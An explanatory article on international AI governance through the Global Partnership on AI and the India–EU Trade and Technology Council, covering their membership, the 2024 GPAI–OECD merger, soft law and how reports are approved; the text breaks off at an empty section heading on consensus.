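# The Global Partnership on AI and the India–EU Trade and Technology Council as venues for international AI governance

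## What are the GPAI and the India–EU council, and what kinds of rule can they make?

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the India–EU Trade and Technology Council are forums in which governments work together on artificial intelligence. They are part of international AI governance, which consists of the treaties, standards, declarations and working arrangements through which states try to steer a technology that companies build and sell across borders. The GPAI is a group of 46 countries and the European Union that works only on AI. The India–EU council has two parties, India and the EU, both of which also belong to the GPAI. Its agenda is much wider and includes semiconductors, electric-vehicle charging and food security as well as AI. Neither forum can pass a law or fine anyone, so any influence they have can come only through governments and companies that choose to use what they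 write.

### The two forums

Fourteen countries and the EU launched the GPAI on 15 June 2020 to support AI that is consistent with human rights and democratic values, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries, merged its own AI work with the GPAI's in July 2024 and provides the secretariat. The merger made every OECD country a member. The membership list in the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* also includes Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia, Singapore and the EU, but not China. Officials meet twice a year in the Plenary, the working body that takes decisions, and ministers meet in the Council. More than 500 specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society advise them. The GPAI mostly produces reports,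 guidance, workshops and online databases, and its ministers issue declarations. Under the merger's concept note (GPAI, 2024), which ministers received for approval in June 2024, the Plenary decides by consensus, so one government's objection can hold up a report, a budget or a new applicant.

The India–EU council is newer. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it on 25 April 2022, and the two sides launched it on 6 February 2023, according to the Commission's *Key outcomes of the second EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2025). India had no such council with any other partner, while the EU already had one with the United States. India sends three ministers, for foreign affairs, commerce and electronics, and the EU sends three commissioners, for technology, trade and research. One of the council's three working groups covers AI,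 along with chips, supercomputing and 6G. According to the launch announcement, quoted in IISD's *EU and India set up Trade and Technology Council* (2023), the council's task is to provide "the political steer" for technical work by officials.

At the launch, the European Commission (2023) expected ministers to meet at least once a year, alternating between the EU and India. They have alternated but met less often than that. The *Brief on India-EU Bilateral Relations* (2026) from India's Ministry of External Affairs lists meetings in Brussels in May 2023, in New Delhi in February 2025 and in Brussels again on 15 July 2026. At the July 2026 meeting, the two sides promised to finish upgrading the council by the end of the year, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU and India deepen technological partnership* (2026).

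### The OECD AI Principles

The GPAI's common ground is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), commonly called the OECD AI Principles, which predates the GPAI. A group of more than 50 experts worked out its substance in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD's member states adopted it on 22 May 2019. A month later, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles that borrowed from it.

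The text has two halves. One contains five principles for everybody who builds, deploys or operates AI:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should bring benefits to people and the planet and help to reduce inequalities.
- Rule of law, human rights and democratic values: developers and operators should respect privacy, equality and labour rights, and keep safeguards such as human oversight.
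- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
- Robustness, security and safety: a system should pose no unreasonable risk in normal use or foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that threatens undue harm.
- Accountability: organisations should keep records of data and decisions, and manage risk at every stage of a system's life.

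The other half recommends that governments invest in AI research, foster access to data and computing power, shape policies that work across borders, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

The Principles use "should" throughout, with loose qualifiers such as "as appropriate", "where feasible and useful" and "consistent with the state of the art". They set no numerical threshold and provide for no inspector or penalty. Two companies could run very different safety programmes and both claim, in good faith, to follow the safety principle. This breadth helps explain how countries with very different laws could all accept the text, but it also makes compliance hard to check. Within five years of a revision, and at least every ten years after that, an OECD committee must report on how adherents are implementing the Principles.

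Member states have revised the text twice. In November 2023 they rewrote its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. The text now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. In May 2024 they added language on misinformation and the passage on overriding and retiring harmful systems, among other things.

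To join the GPAI today, a country must adhere to the OECD AI Principles. GPAI members noted at the time of the merger that existing members had either done so or accepted the same principles, which were copied word for word into the GPAI's terms of reference. The OECD counts 47 adherents to the Principles.

### Binding law and soft law

Binding law creates legal duties, so a state that breaks it acts unlawfully even if no one can punish it. Soft law states how governments or companies ought to behave without creating such a duty. The OECD can make both. By its own classification, an OECD Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain from it, while a Recommendation is a political commitment with only an expectation that adherents "will do their best". The OECD AI Principles are soft law because its members chose to adopt them as a Recommendation. The GPAI is based on these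 principles and has no instrument stronger than a declaration.

The main example of binding law on AI between states is the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The convention will take effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. By October 2026 only the EU had done so, according to the record of ratifications in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states, because the EU is not a member state. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed the convention,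 but India has not.

Even if the convention enters into force, it would leave its parties considerable freedom over how to regulate the conduct of private companies, the issue that matters most for AI. Each party may apply the convention's obligations to companies or address their conduct by other suitable means. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, while Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act, a binding statute that it passed in June 2024 and that applies to companies regardless of what happens to the convention.

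A binding rule creates a duty, but that duty can be light or take a long time to apply. The OECD Principles went from the first expert meeting to adoption in about eight months. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and still needed ratifications two years later. Governments that want a common text quickly therefore have a reason to prefer soft law, as do governments that would rather not be bound.

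### What each kind of document obliges a government to do

International lawyers judge whether a document is legally binding by asking whether the parties meant to create legal duties, whatever the document is called. The wording is usually the best evidence of that intent.

A declaration is a statement that ministers adopt together. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists four, from Tokyo in November 2022 to Belgrade in December 2024. In Belgrade, the ministers of the GPAI (2024) affirmed a commitment to analysis and best practice, called upon "all stakeholders" to engage with them, and looked forward to welcoming new members. The most concrete undertaking in the text is to meet again in Bratislava. A government that did nothing about AI would have broken no legal duty, but other governments and critics at home could later quote the declaration against its ministers.

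In February 2026 the GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi and issued an even weaker document, a summary by the meeting's two chairs, Singapore and Korea. Members welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia and set out priorities such as the analysis of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence (GPAI, 2026). A chairs' summary records what the chairs heard, so the other ministers don't have to negotiate every line but are also less committed to its contents.

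The India–EU council issues joint statements, the two-party equivalent of declarations. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published one as *Joint statement on the second meeting of the EU-India Trade and Technology* (2025). According to the European Commission's account of that meeting, the two sides "agreed to work towards" compatible digital public infrastructure and "will explore" joint research on chip design. They also undertook to deepen cooperation on AI between the European AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI policy and enforcement) and the IndiaAI Mission (the Indian government's programme to fund and promote AI). This commitment is no more binding than the Belgrade text, but it is easier to check because people can ask the two named offices what they have done.

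Technical standards work differently, since their users are mostly engineers. Specialised standards bodies write them to set out how to build, test or document a product. A standard doesn't bind governments by itself, but it gains force when a legislature refers to it in a law or a public buyer writes it into a contract. Neither forum writes such standards, though the OECD Principles ask governments to promote global ones for AI, and the India–EU council has agreed to hold a dialogue on harmonising standards for vehicle charging.

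A government that joins a treaty takes on duties that the other parties can invoke against it. Signing signals an intention to join and requires the state not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. The full obligations apply once the state has ratified the treaty and it is in force. India and the EU are about to have a large treaty of this kind, a free trade agreement that their council did not produce. They finished negotiating it in January 2026, and The New Indian Express' *India, EU resolve to boost tech and investment ties* (2026) gives December as the month for signing.

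Oddly, the firmest promise that a country makes on entering the GPAI concerns money. New members commit to dues of EUR 20,000 a year.

### The two forums compared

| | GPAI | India–EU council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 46 countries and the EU | India and the EU |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Agreement of both sides |
| Secretariat | OECD, in Paris | No separate one in the European Commission's or the Indian ministry's accounts |
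| Budget | OECD core budget, plus EUR 20,000 a year from members that do not pay into it (EUR 54,000 before the merger) | No budget of its own in those accounts; projects draw on other funds |
| Outputs | Reports, guidance, databases, workshops, declarations | Joint statements, dialogues, joint projects |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding |

The chronology below combines the OECD's history of its AI work, Indian and EU records of the India–EU council, and the dates of the Council of Europe convention.

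| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 December 2018 | Canada publishes the mandate for an international AI panel with France |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD AI Principles |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles |
| 15 June 2020 | Launch of the GPAI |
| 25 April 2022 | Announcement of the India–EU council |
| November 2022 | GPAI declaration, Tokyo |
| 6 February 2023 | Launch of the India–EU council |
| May 2023 | First India–EU council meeting, Brussels |
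| 8 November 2023 | New OECD definition of an AI system |
| December 2023 | GPAI declaration, New Delhi |
| 3 May 2024 | Revision of the OECD AI Principles |
| 3–4 July 2024 | GPAI–OECD merger and second New Delhi declaration |
| 5 September 2024 | First signatures of the Council of Europe convention |
| 4 December 2024 | GPAI declaration, Belgrade |
| 28 February 2025 | Second India–EU council meeting, New Delhi |
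| 27 January 2026 | India–EU summit, New Delhi |
| 20 February 2026 | GPAI Council meeting, New Delhi |
| 15 May 2026 | EU ratification of the Council of Europe convention |
| 15 July 2026 | Third India–EU council meeting, Brussels |
| December 2026 | Planned signing of the India–EU free trade agreement |

### Three tests of influence

Since neither forum can compel anyone, counting its documents reveals little about its effect. Three questions get closer:

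1. Reuse: did a legislature, regulator or standards body take over the forum's text?
2. Action: did a government or company do something because of it, such as spend money, change a procedure or publish information?
3. Counterfactual: would they have done the same without the forum?

Reuse is the easiest kind of influence to establish, because anyone can compare the wording and dates of two texts. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in laws, regulations or guidance. If the wording matches, the OECD has influenced those texts, but only in a limited way, because a definition determines which systems a law covers and not what the law requires of them. A legislature may copy the definition and ignore all the principles that follow it.

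Evidence of action has to be something other than another meeting or statement. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore similarly argues in *The EU-India Trade and Technology Council* that the council's effectiveness depends on "translating dialogue into deliverables", meaning projects, investments and shared standards. One such deliverable is GANANA, an India–EU supercomputing project that also aims to build capacity for AI applications. At the February 2025 meeting, the two sides confirmed that they would both fund it.

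GANANA also shows why it is hard to tell what would have happened without the council. Its EU money, nearly €5 million, comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, which funds many projects that no trade and technology council has discussed. The council may have brought the two sides to agreement sooner, or ministers may have announced something that was already under way. Official statements rarely contain the evidence about timing and motive needed to tell which happened.

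The GPAI's admission rules also make its effect on national policy harder to measure. The OECD's conditions for joining require an applicant to demonstrate a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI", so the members are countries that were already active on AI policy. If they have more AI laws and safeguards than non-members, some of that gap, possibly most of it, will have existed before they joined.

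## Why was the GPAI created, and why did it merge with the OECD's AI work?

Canada and France conceived the GPAI as an expert panel that would advise governments on AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does on the climate. The body that launched in June 2020 had a narrower job, because the United States would not join a body that made policy. It then struggled with funding and with disagreements about the role of its experts. When the agreement hosting its secretariat at the OECD expired, its members decided to merge it with the OECD's AI work.

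### The proposal for an expert panel

Ministers from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, first proposed international governance of AI in Takamatsu, Japan, in 2016, according to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) from the US think tank Brookings. Canada took up the idea when it chaired the G7 in 2018. On 7 June that year, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron called for an "international study group" on AI. They wanted it to become a global point of reference for research results and best practices, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

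By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on AI. Trudeau and ministers from both countries announced its mandate at a G7 conference, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The mandate, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, was to "conduct analysis in order to guide AI policy development" and to write reports and assessments when members asked for them. Under the French government's draft organisation sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, participating countries would also have committed, before the experts had written any conclusions, to "consider and advance" them.

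### The US objections

Six of the seven G7 governments backed the plan, but the United States held out (Simonite, 2020, *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*). Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed". She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed. Canada and France had tried to address the worry about duplication. In October 2019 Macron announced that the OECD would host the secretariat (French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*). Parker's warning about duplication still proved fair. When the members proposed the merger in 2024, they listed "reducing costs and duplication" among its benefits in the GPAI concept note.

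The United States reversed its position and joined in May 2020, when the G7's technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership. According to Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, explained that he wanted democracies to agree on shared principles to counter China, and that he had obtained changes to the group's scope so that it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". Brookings adds that Washington hoped to shape the new body from inside and supported both the OECD as its host and the OECD AI Principles as its foundation.

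Brookings also attributes the change of name from International Panel to Global Partnership to US membership, saying the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. The timing doesn't quite fit, because Simonite was already using the new name in January 2020, more than four months before the United States joined. Canada and France may have dropped the word "panel" as a concession while they were still trying to persuade the United States to join.

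GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) include the limit that Kratsios described. Under these terms, the partnership worked on applying AI and putting the OECD's principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Ministers agreed to welcome and discuss the experts' annual report, much less than the French draft had asked of them.

### The first structure

Of the 14 countries that launched the GPAI with the EU on 15 June 2020, only India and Singapore were outside the OECD. The UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set up working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The members also wanted the experts to look at how AI could help with COVID-19. The OECD (2020) acknowledged that the terms on which it would host the secretariat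 were not yet final on launch day.

The members revised their rules in Tokyo in November 2022. By then the GPAI had these parts:

- Ministers met once a year as the Ministerial Council, which admitted members and approved the themes of the experts' work.
- Officials from every member met three times a year as the Executive Council. They appointed the experts and approved projects and budgets.
- The experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group, elected its chair and worked in the four working groups.
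- A Steering Committee, with six seats for governments and six for experts, drew up the annual work plan. The governments' chair and the experts' chair led it together.
- Support centres in Montreal and Paris organised the experts' meetings and projects, at the expense of Canada and France. Montreal looked after responsible AI and data governance, and Paris the other two groups, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*.
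- The secretariat at the OECD served the councils and the Steering Committee, but stayed out of the substance of the experts' work.

GPAI had 150 experts in 2023, according to its *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). Of these, 56% were scientists, 21% came from industry and only 2% came from trade unions. They were unpaid and did not represent a country or an employer. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) states that all members of that group "act with full independence", whether a government nominated them or they put themselves forward.

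The GPAI's terms of reference supported that claim on the most important point by making a working group's reports the "sole responsibility" of its experts. Governments could comment on drafts but had no vote on the finished text. They exercised control earlier, by choosing the themes and approving each year's projects. Any single member could also block a significant collaboration with an outside funder. Every publication had to carry a disclaimer that the GPAI was separate from the OECD, although the two shared a building and, through the secretariat, some staff.

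### The failed hosting talks

The OECD housed GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI members spent that year negotiating a new one but failed to agree. The secretariat's concept note on the merger reports this failure but does not explain it. Members then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, and set up a small working group to find a lasting arrangement.

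That group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it gave the Executive Council two options. Members could keep the GPAI's governance structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or they could give up that structure and stay at the OECD by combining the GPAI with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI's name. The council chose the merger the same day.

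Time alone would have made it hard to set up a secretariat outside the OECD, which would have needed a legal home, staff and money in less than four months. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. The GPAI's 29 members each owed EUR 54,000 a year towards the secretariat, so even if all of them had paid, it would have received less than EUR 1.6 million a year. The gap is large, although the two figures aren't fully comparable because Canada and France paid for their centres separately.

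The last stage was hurried, with the hosting arrangement due to expire on 30 June. Officials approved the plan on 4 June on condition that the secretariat clarify the role of the expert centres. One member, which the secretariat did not name, then asked for clearer wording on equal treatment and on control of the budget. Macron and Trudeau discussed the GPAI privately at the G7 summit in Italy that month, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024). Officials approved the revised text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment in writing, with silence counting as approval.

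### India's term as chair

India was the GPAI's lead chair during these negotiations, and it wanted a larger organisation with more members from poorer countries. Before its term began, Indian official Abhishek Singh promised "a greater involvement of the global south", as quoted in Swarajya's *As new chair of the Global Partnership on AI, India can help*.

Ministers met in New Delhi on 13 December 2023 and supported much of this programme in the GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023). They endorsed India's plan for "collaborative AI", which would give members fairer access to computing power, datasets, software and testbeds. They also added sustainable agriculture as a theme. They reaffirmed their commitment to the GPAI's "independent and unique identity", although its hosting agreement ran out that month and no successor agreement was in sight. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister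 of state for IT, told reporters that the declaration would put the GPAI "at the front and centre" of shaping AI, according to Outlook Business' *Global Partnership on AI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2023).

By the next New Delhi meeting, on 3–4 July 2024, the commitment to independence had weakened. In their second declaration, the ministers of the GPAI (2024) recalled that they had "stated" their dedication to an independent identity, but in the same paragraph they reaffirmed only the aim of a diverse membership. They then announced the integrated partnership with the OECD, "on equal footing" and under the GPAI's name, and agreed to merge the two organisations' expert groups. The GPAI immediately stopped updating its own website and directed visitors to the OECD's.

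India's stated aims were compatible with either a merger or a secretariat outside the OECD. A merger would bring in many more members quickly, while a separate secretariat would better protect the GPAI's independence. By the summer of 2024 India was presenting the merger as its own success. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024), which relied on government insiders, reported that the Indian ministry had spent six months negotiating to bring OECD countries into the GPAI and to make it the leading authority on AI. The headline called the GPAI a "global AI regulator", though it was given no regulatory powers. Science|Business described the same deal as turning the GPAI into "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which countries outside the OECD have a say.

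The second description is closer to how the organisation runs, since OECD staff operate it under OECD rules. But India gained an equal seat in a body that includes all 38 OECD countries, without having to join the OECD.

The promised growth in membership has been slow. The merged partnership had 44 member countries, according to the OECD (2024), and Firstpost reported plans to reach 65. Today it has 46, plus the EU. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, said at the time of the merger that lower costs would make it easier for developing countries to join and that "Africa is a focus". The two countries that have joined since then, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are both rich, and Senegal is still the only African member.

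### Money, structure and mission

Brookings argues that the old GPAI struggled because of its budget, structure and mission, and that the merger would fix all three. Its case is strongest on the budget. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. According to Brookings, the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff changes and slowed the GPAI's early work. The GPAI's own papers also suggest that its funding was uncertain. The annual shares were formally voluntary, and in the GPAI's 2022 *Ministerial Declaration* from Tokyo, ministers were still encouraging members to pay for the secretariat and a proposed project fund.

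Under the merger, the OECD's core budget pays for most of the secretariat, and members that don't contribute to that budget pay a fee of EUR 20,000, compared with the old EUR 54,000. The six non-OECD countries that belonged in July 2024 would together pay EUR 120,000. This arrangement gives the partnership a much steadier income, but it limits the "equal footing" of the New Delhi declaration, because the budget the partnership approves is part of the OECD's overall budget, which OECD members adopt.

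Brookings contends that the centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, so other members saw the GPAI as a Canadian and French project. Under the rules, the centres were to provide only "operational and administrative assistance" and leave the content to the experts. The complaint is therefore about how the centres worked in practice, since whoever organises the meetings and handles the project money can have a good deal of influence. Funding made the problem worse, because governments find it very hard to pay into a centre that belongs to another government.

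Japan opened a third centre, in Tokyo, but only on 1 July 2024, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025). Two days later, ministers met to announce the merger. The three centres now have seats on the Steering Group and can propose projects, while the OECD secretariat carries out the main programme. The centres' own governments still fund them, so the GPAI could lose a centre if Canada or France cut funding.

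Brookings considers the GPAI's mission its deepest problem. Experts had joined believing they would help make policy, as the 2018 Canadian mandate suggested, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should make policy and the GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts' reports support this account. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022, the group's outgoing chair, Joanna Shields, said the GPAI's role was to "set the standards" for using AI, although the rules that ministers approved that year excluded standard-setting. Shields also appealed to governments to trust and listen to the experts, and the group's main recommendation was that members repair the relationship and adopt some of its projects.

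Little had improved a year later. The next chair, Inma Martinez, wrote in the GPAI report for 2023 that the first workshop to bring members and experts together to design projects took place because the experts and the centres "fought hard for it". The organisers dropped one of its three tracks, on climate change, because too few people wanted to attend. Meanwhile, the OECD's separate expert network was helping to produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking AI incidents. Experts who wanted governments to use their work had good reason to prefer the OECD's network to the GPAI's.

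Brookings's confidence in the merger was a prediction, because it published its analysis in September 2024, before the merged Plenary was due to hold its first official meeting. The ministers of the GPAI (2026) have since "underlined the success of the integrated partnership", but they were judging their own decision. A better argument for the merger is that the other option, a secretariat outside the OECD, would have left most of these problems in place. The GPAI would still have had voluntary funding and an expert network that competed with the OECD's.

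### The cost to the experts' independence

But the same option would have left the experts' rights intact. A comparison of the GPAI's 2022 terms of reference with its 2024 concept note shows that the merger rewrote them.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of experts | Members nominate up to three each, and others nominate themselves; officials appoint them for three years | Members nominate them or the secretariat invites them, with no time limit |
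| Role in decisions | Votes on the Steering Committee, with half the seats | Seats on a Steering Group that takes no decisions, and observer status in the Plenary |
| Writing of reports | Experts write and approve them | The secretariat writes them in consultation with experts |
| Approval by governments | None for the experts' finished reports | Consensus of the Plenary for anything under the GPAI's name |
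| Decisions among governments | Two-thirds majority if a member objects | Consensus |

The most serious change is in who approves reports. Suppose a working group found that several members' police forces were misusing facial recognition. Under the old rules, its experts could publish the finding under the GPAI's name, with a disclaimer, even if those governments protested. Today any one of those governments could block it. A member can also delay something it supports. At the first ministerial meeting after the merger, in December 2024, every delegation supported the Belgrade declaration, but it had to wait because one delegation needed more time for approval at home, according to the GPAI's summary record (2025).

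On the other hand, their earlier independence had given the experts little influence. Their reports carried a warning that they reflected personal opinions, so a government could welcome one in public and then ignore it. A government will find it harder to disown a report it has approved. Government approval was also part of the model that Canada and France started from, since governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. But scientists draft the IPCC's reports, while OECD officials now draft the GPAI's. The experts have better access than before, with standing seats in the meetings where governments discuss the work, but they can no longer publish under the GPAI's name without permission.

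Under the GPAI concept note, experts and centres may still run projects outside the official programme, under a separate "affiliated" brand. Members get three weeks to comment on each proposal, but the note gives them no veto. The partnership doesn't pay for these projects, so experts have to find money elsewhere, most obviously from the three governments that fund the centres. An innovation workshop in Tokyo in May 2025 seems to have followed this route. The Tokyo centre organised it with the other two centres, and the GPAI's plan for the year listed it as a "GPAI-associated project", according to the ITU Association of Japan.

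## Who can join the GPAI, and who decides what it works on?

The GPAI has worked by consensus since the merger, so each member can block almost anything. Ordinary members have a harder time starting something, because OECD officials draft the reports and a smaller group of governments prepares the proposals that the full membership decides on.

### How a country joins

A government that wants to join starts by emailing the secretariat, which it can do at any time. After a preliminary check it may receive an application form. Under the OECD's conditions for membership, it has to show that it meets three requirements, and it has to go on meeting them as a member:

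- It adheres to the OECD AI Principles.
- It already plays an active part in promoting responsible AI, grounded in human rights, both at home and internationally.
- It can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to the GPAI's work.

An applicant country must also commit to the annual fee of EUR 20,000. It may attend meetings by invitation while members consider the application. Members receive the application form exactly as the country submitted it and decide by consensus. The country then completes its entry by exchanging letters with the OECD.

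Outsiders can check adherence to the Principles, because the OECD reports which countries have adhered. The other two requirements depend on the members' judgement. The published conditions don't set a minimum number of AI laws or experts, and the procedure doesn't involve an outside assessor. The conditions also don't include a way to review or expel a member that stops meeting them. If the Plenary had to decide such a case by consensus, that member could presumably block its own removal.

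Adhering to the Principles doesn't automatically make a country a GPAI member. The OECD (2024) counted eight adherents in December 2023 that were not OECD members. Four of them, Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine, are not in the GPAI today, though they may never have applied. India, Senegal and Serbia were GPAI members at the time but not among the eight. They had instead accepted the copy of the Principles in the GPAI's old terms of reference, an option new applicants don't have.

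### The admission of Malta and Saudi Arabia

Malta was one of the eight adherents in 2023, and Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation*, 2025). On 13 February 2026, Malta's economy minister, Silvio Schembri, announced that the GPAI had formally accepted Malta's application (Government of Malta, *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026). GPAI ministers met in New Delhi a week later and welcomed both countries. This followed the rules, under which the Plenary decides on new members before ministers welcome them.

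Saudi Arabia took part in the GPAI's work before ministers welcomed it. Its delegation was one of 16 that contributed to an OECD paper on agentic AI published on 13 February, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* (2026). It probably did so as an applicant, since the rules allow applicants to take part by invitation. It attended its first Plenary as a member in Paris on 9–11 June 2026, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member* (2026).

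Very little is public about how members assessed either country. The chairs' summary of the New Delhi meeting presents the two admissions as a sign of the GPAI's "momentum" and gives no reasons for them. Otherwise, there are only the new members' accounts of their own merits. The Government of Malta credited its digital regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, whose chief executive said that joining the GPAI recognised the country's work on digital regulation, innovation and literacy.

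Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority pointed to more than 60 policies the country had submitted to the OECD's online policy observatory, the third-highest total of any country, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). Saudi Gazette had earlier listed a data protection law, guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes, and the accreditation of more than 45 AI companies.

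The number of submissions is reasonable evidence that Saudi Arabia is active on AI policy. It is much weaker evidence that its policies are "grounded in human rights", as the same requirement demands, because it measures how much a government has reported, not what the policies do. Members may have examined this point closely in private, or hardly at all. They don't have to publish an assessment, so outsiders can't tell how strictly they apply the requirement, and the next applicant can't learn from the decision what standard it must meet.

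### The governing bodies

The merger's concept note (GPAI, 2024) divides the work among four bodies.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does | How often it meets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plenary | Officials from all members, with observers | Decides on new members, the work programme, the budget and reports | At least twice a year |
| Council | Ministers from all members, with senior observers | Gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions | Normally once a year |
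| Steering Group | Some members, the three expert centres, leaders of expert groups, and outside organisations | Prepares agendas and proposals but decides nothing | About once a month |
| Secretariat | OECD staff | Organises meetings, drafts documents and carries out the programme | Works full time |

The Plenary met five times between November 2024 and June 2026. Delegates should receive documents three weeks before a meeting. They can make decisions between meetings by written procedure. Each year, the Plenary chooses the members of the Steering Group from governments interested in serving.

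Each year it also chooses, by consensus, one or two chairs to lead the Plenary, the Steering Group and the Council. India, the GPAI's lead chair at the time of the merger, shared the job for the rest of 2024 with Slovakia, which led the OECD's working party on AI governance. Serbia and Slovakia were co-chairs in 2025. South Korea and Singapore took over in 2026, according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). Every pair so far has included one OECD country and one non-OECD country. The concept note doesn't require this, but members seem to have done it to make the merger look balanced.

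The chairs are expected to host the Council and pay for it, because the regular budget doesn't cover ministerial meetings. This could discourage poorer members from volunteering to chair, although the rules allow other arrangements. In February 2026, for instance, India hosted the meeting that Singapore and South Korea chaired. Members had planned to hold the previous meeting in Bratislava at the end of 2025, but the OECD's list of GPAI declarations includes none from Bratislava.

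### How a report gets written and approved

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an OECD paper, illustrates the process well because work on it began before the merger and finished afterwards. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a breakdown of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. The paper proposes 29 items of information for incident reports, seven of them mandatory. The table compares the GPAI's current procedure with the paper's history.

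| Step | The incident paper | What a member can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Plenary adopts a work programme | An OECD expert group had worked on incidents since January 2023, before this step existed | Block the topic |
| The secretariat writes an outline with experts, then takes it to the Steering Group and the Plenary | The OECD began the work under its own earlier procedure | Ask for changes |
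| The secretariat writes the full text in consultation with experts | Three OECD officials wrote it, and the expert group discussed it four times between February and October 2024 | Nominate experts and send comments |
| The Plenary discusses the draft | The OECD's working party discussed it in June 2024 and the GPAI Plenary in November | Ask for changes or warn of an objection |
| The Plenary approves the text and releases it | Members approved it by written procedure on 13 December 2024 | Block publication |
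| The OECD publishes it with both logos | The final version is dated 3 March 2025 | Nothing further under the procedure |

A member can block a report only when the Plenary adopts the programme or approves the finished text. At the other stages, a member can only ask for changes. But because any government can block the final version, officials have good reason to accept a government's requests earlier, or to leave out passages they expect it to dislike. Members may therefore have a large effect on what the GPAI publishes even if they rarely use their veto.

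Members could agree on the incident paper fairly easily because it is meant to complement national reporting rules and leaves each country free to decide how to respond to an incident. A paper that ranked governments by their record on AI incidents would also have needed every member's agreement, and it is hard to imagine all of them giving it.

The paper's history also shows how the merger gave countries outside the OECD more say. Perset and Aranda (2024) had written the definitions the framework is based on, and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved them in March 2024. Nine months later, the framework itself needed the approval of the GPAI's members. By then, India, Brazil and Senegal could have blocked a text that would previously have needed only the committee's consent.

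A text can be approved without every government having worked on it. The paper on agentic AI went to the Plenary in November 2025 and to a workshop of more than 190 experts. According to PPC Land, it incorporates comments from Saudi Arabia and from only 15 of the 44 countries that were then members. The other 29 may have been satisfied with the draft or had nobody available to study it. Consensus requires only that nobody objects, so a government with a large AI ministry is likely to have more influence on the wording than one with a single official covering the subject.

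### How consensus works in practice

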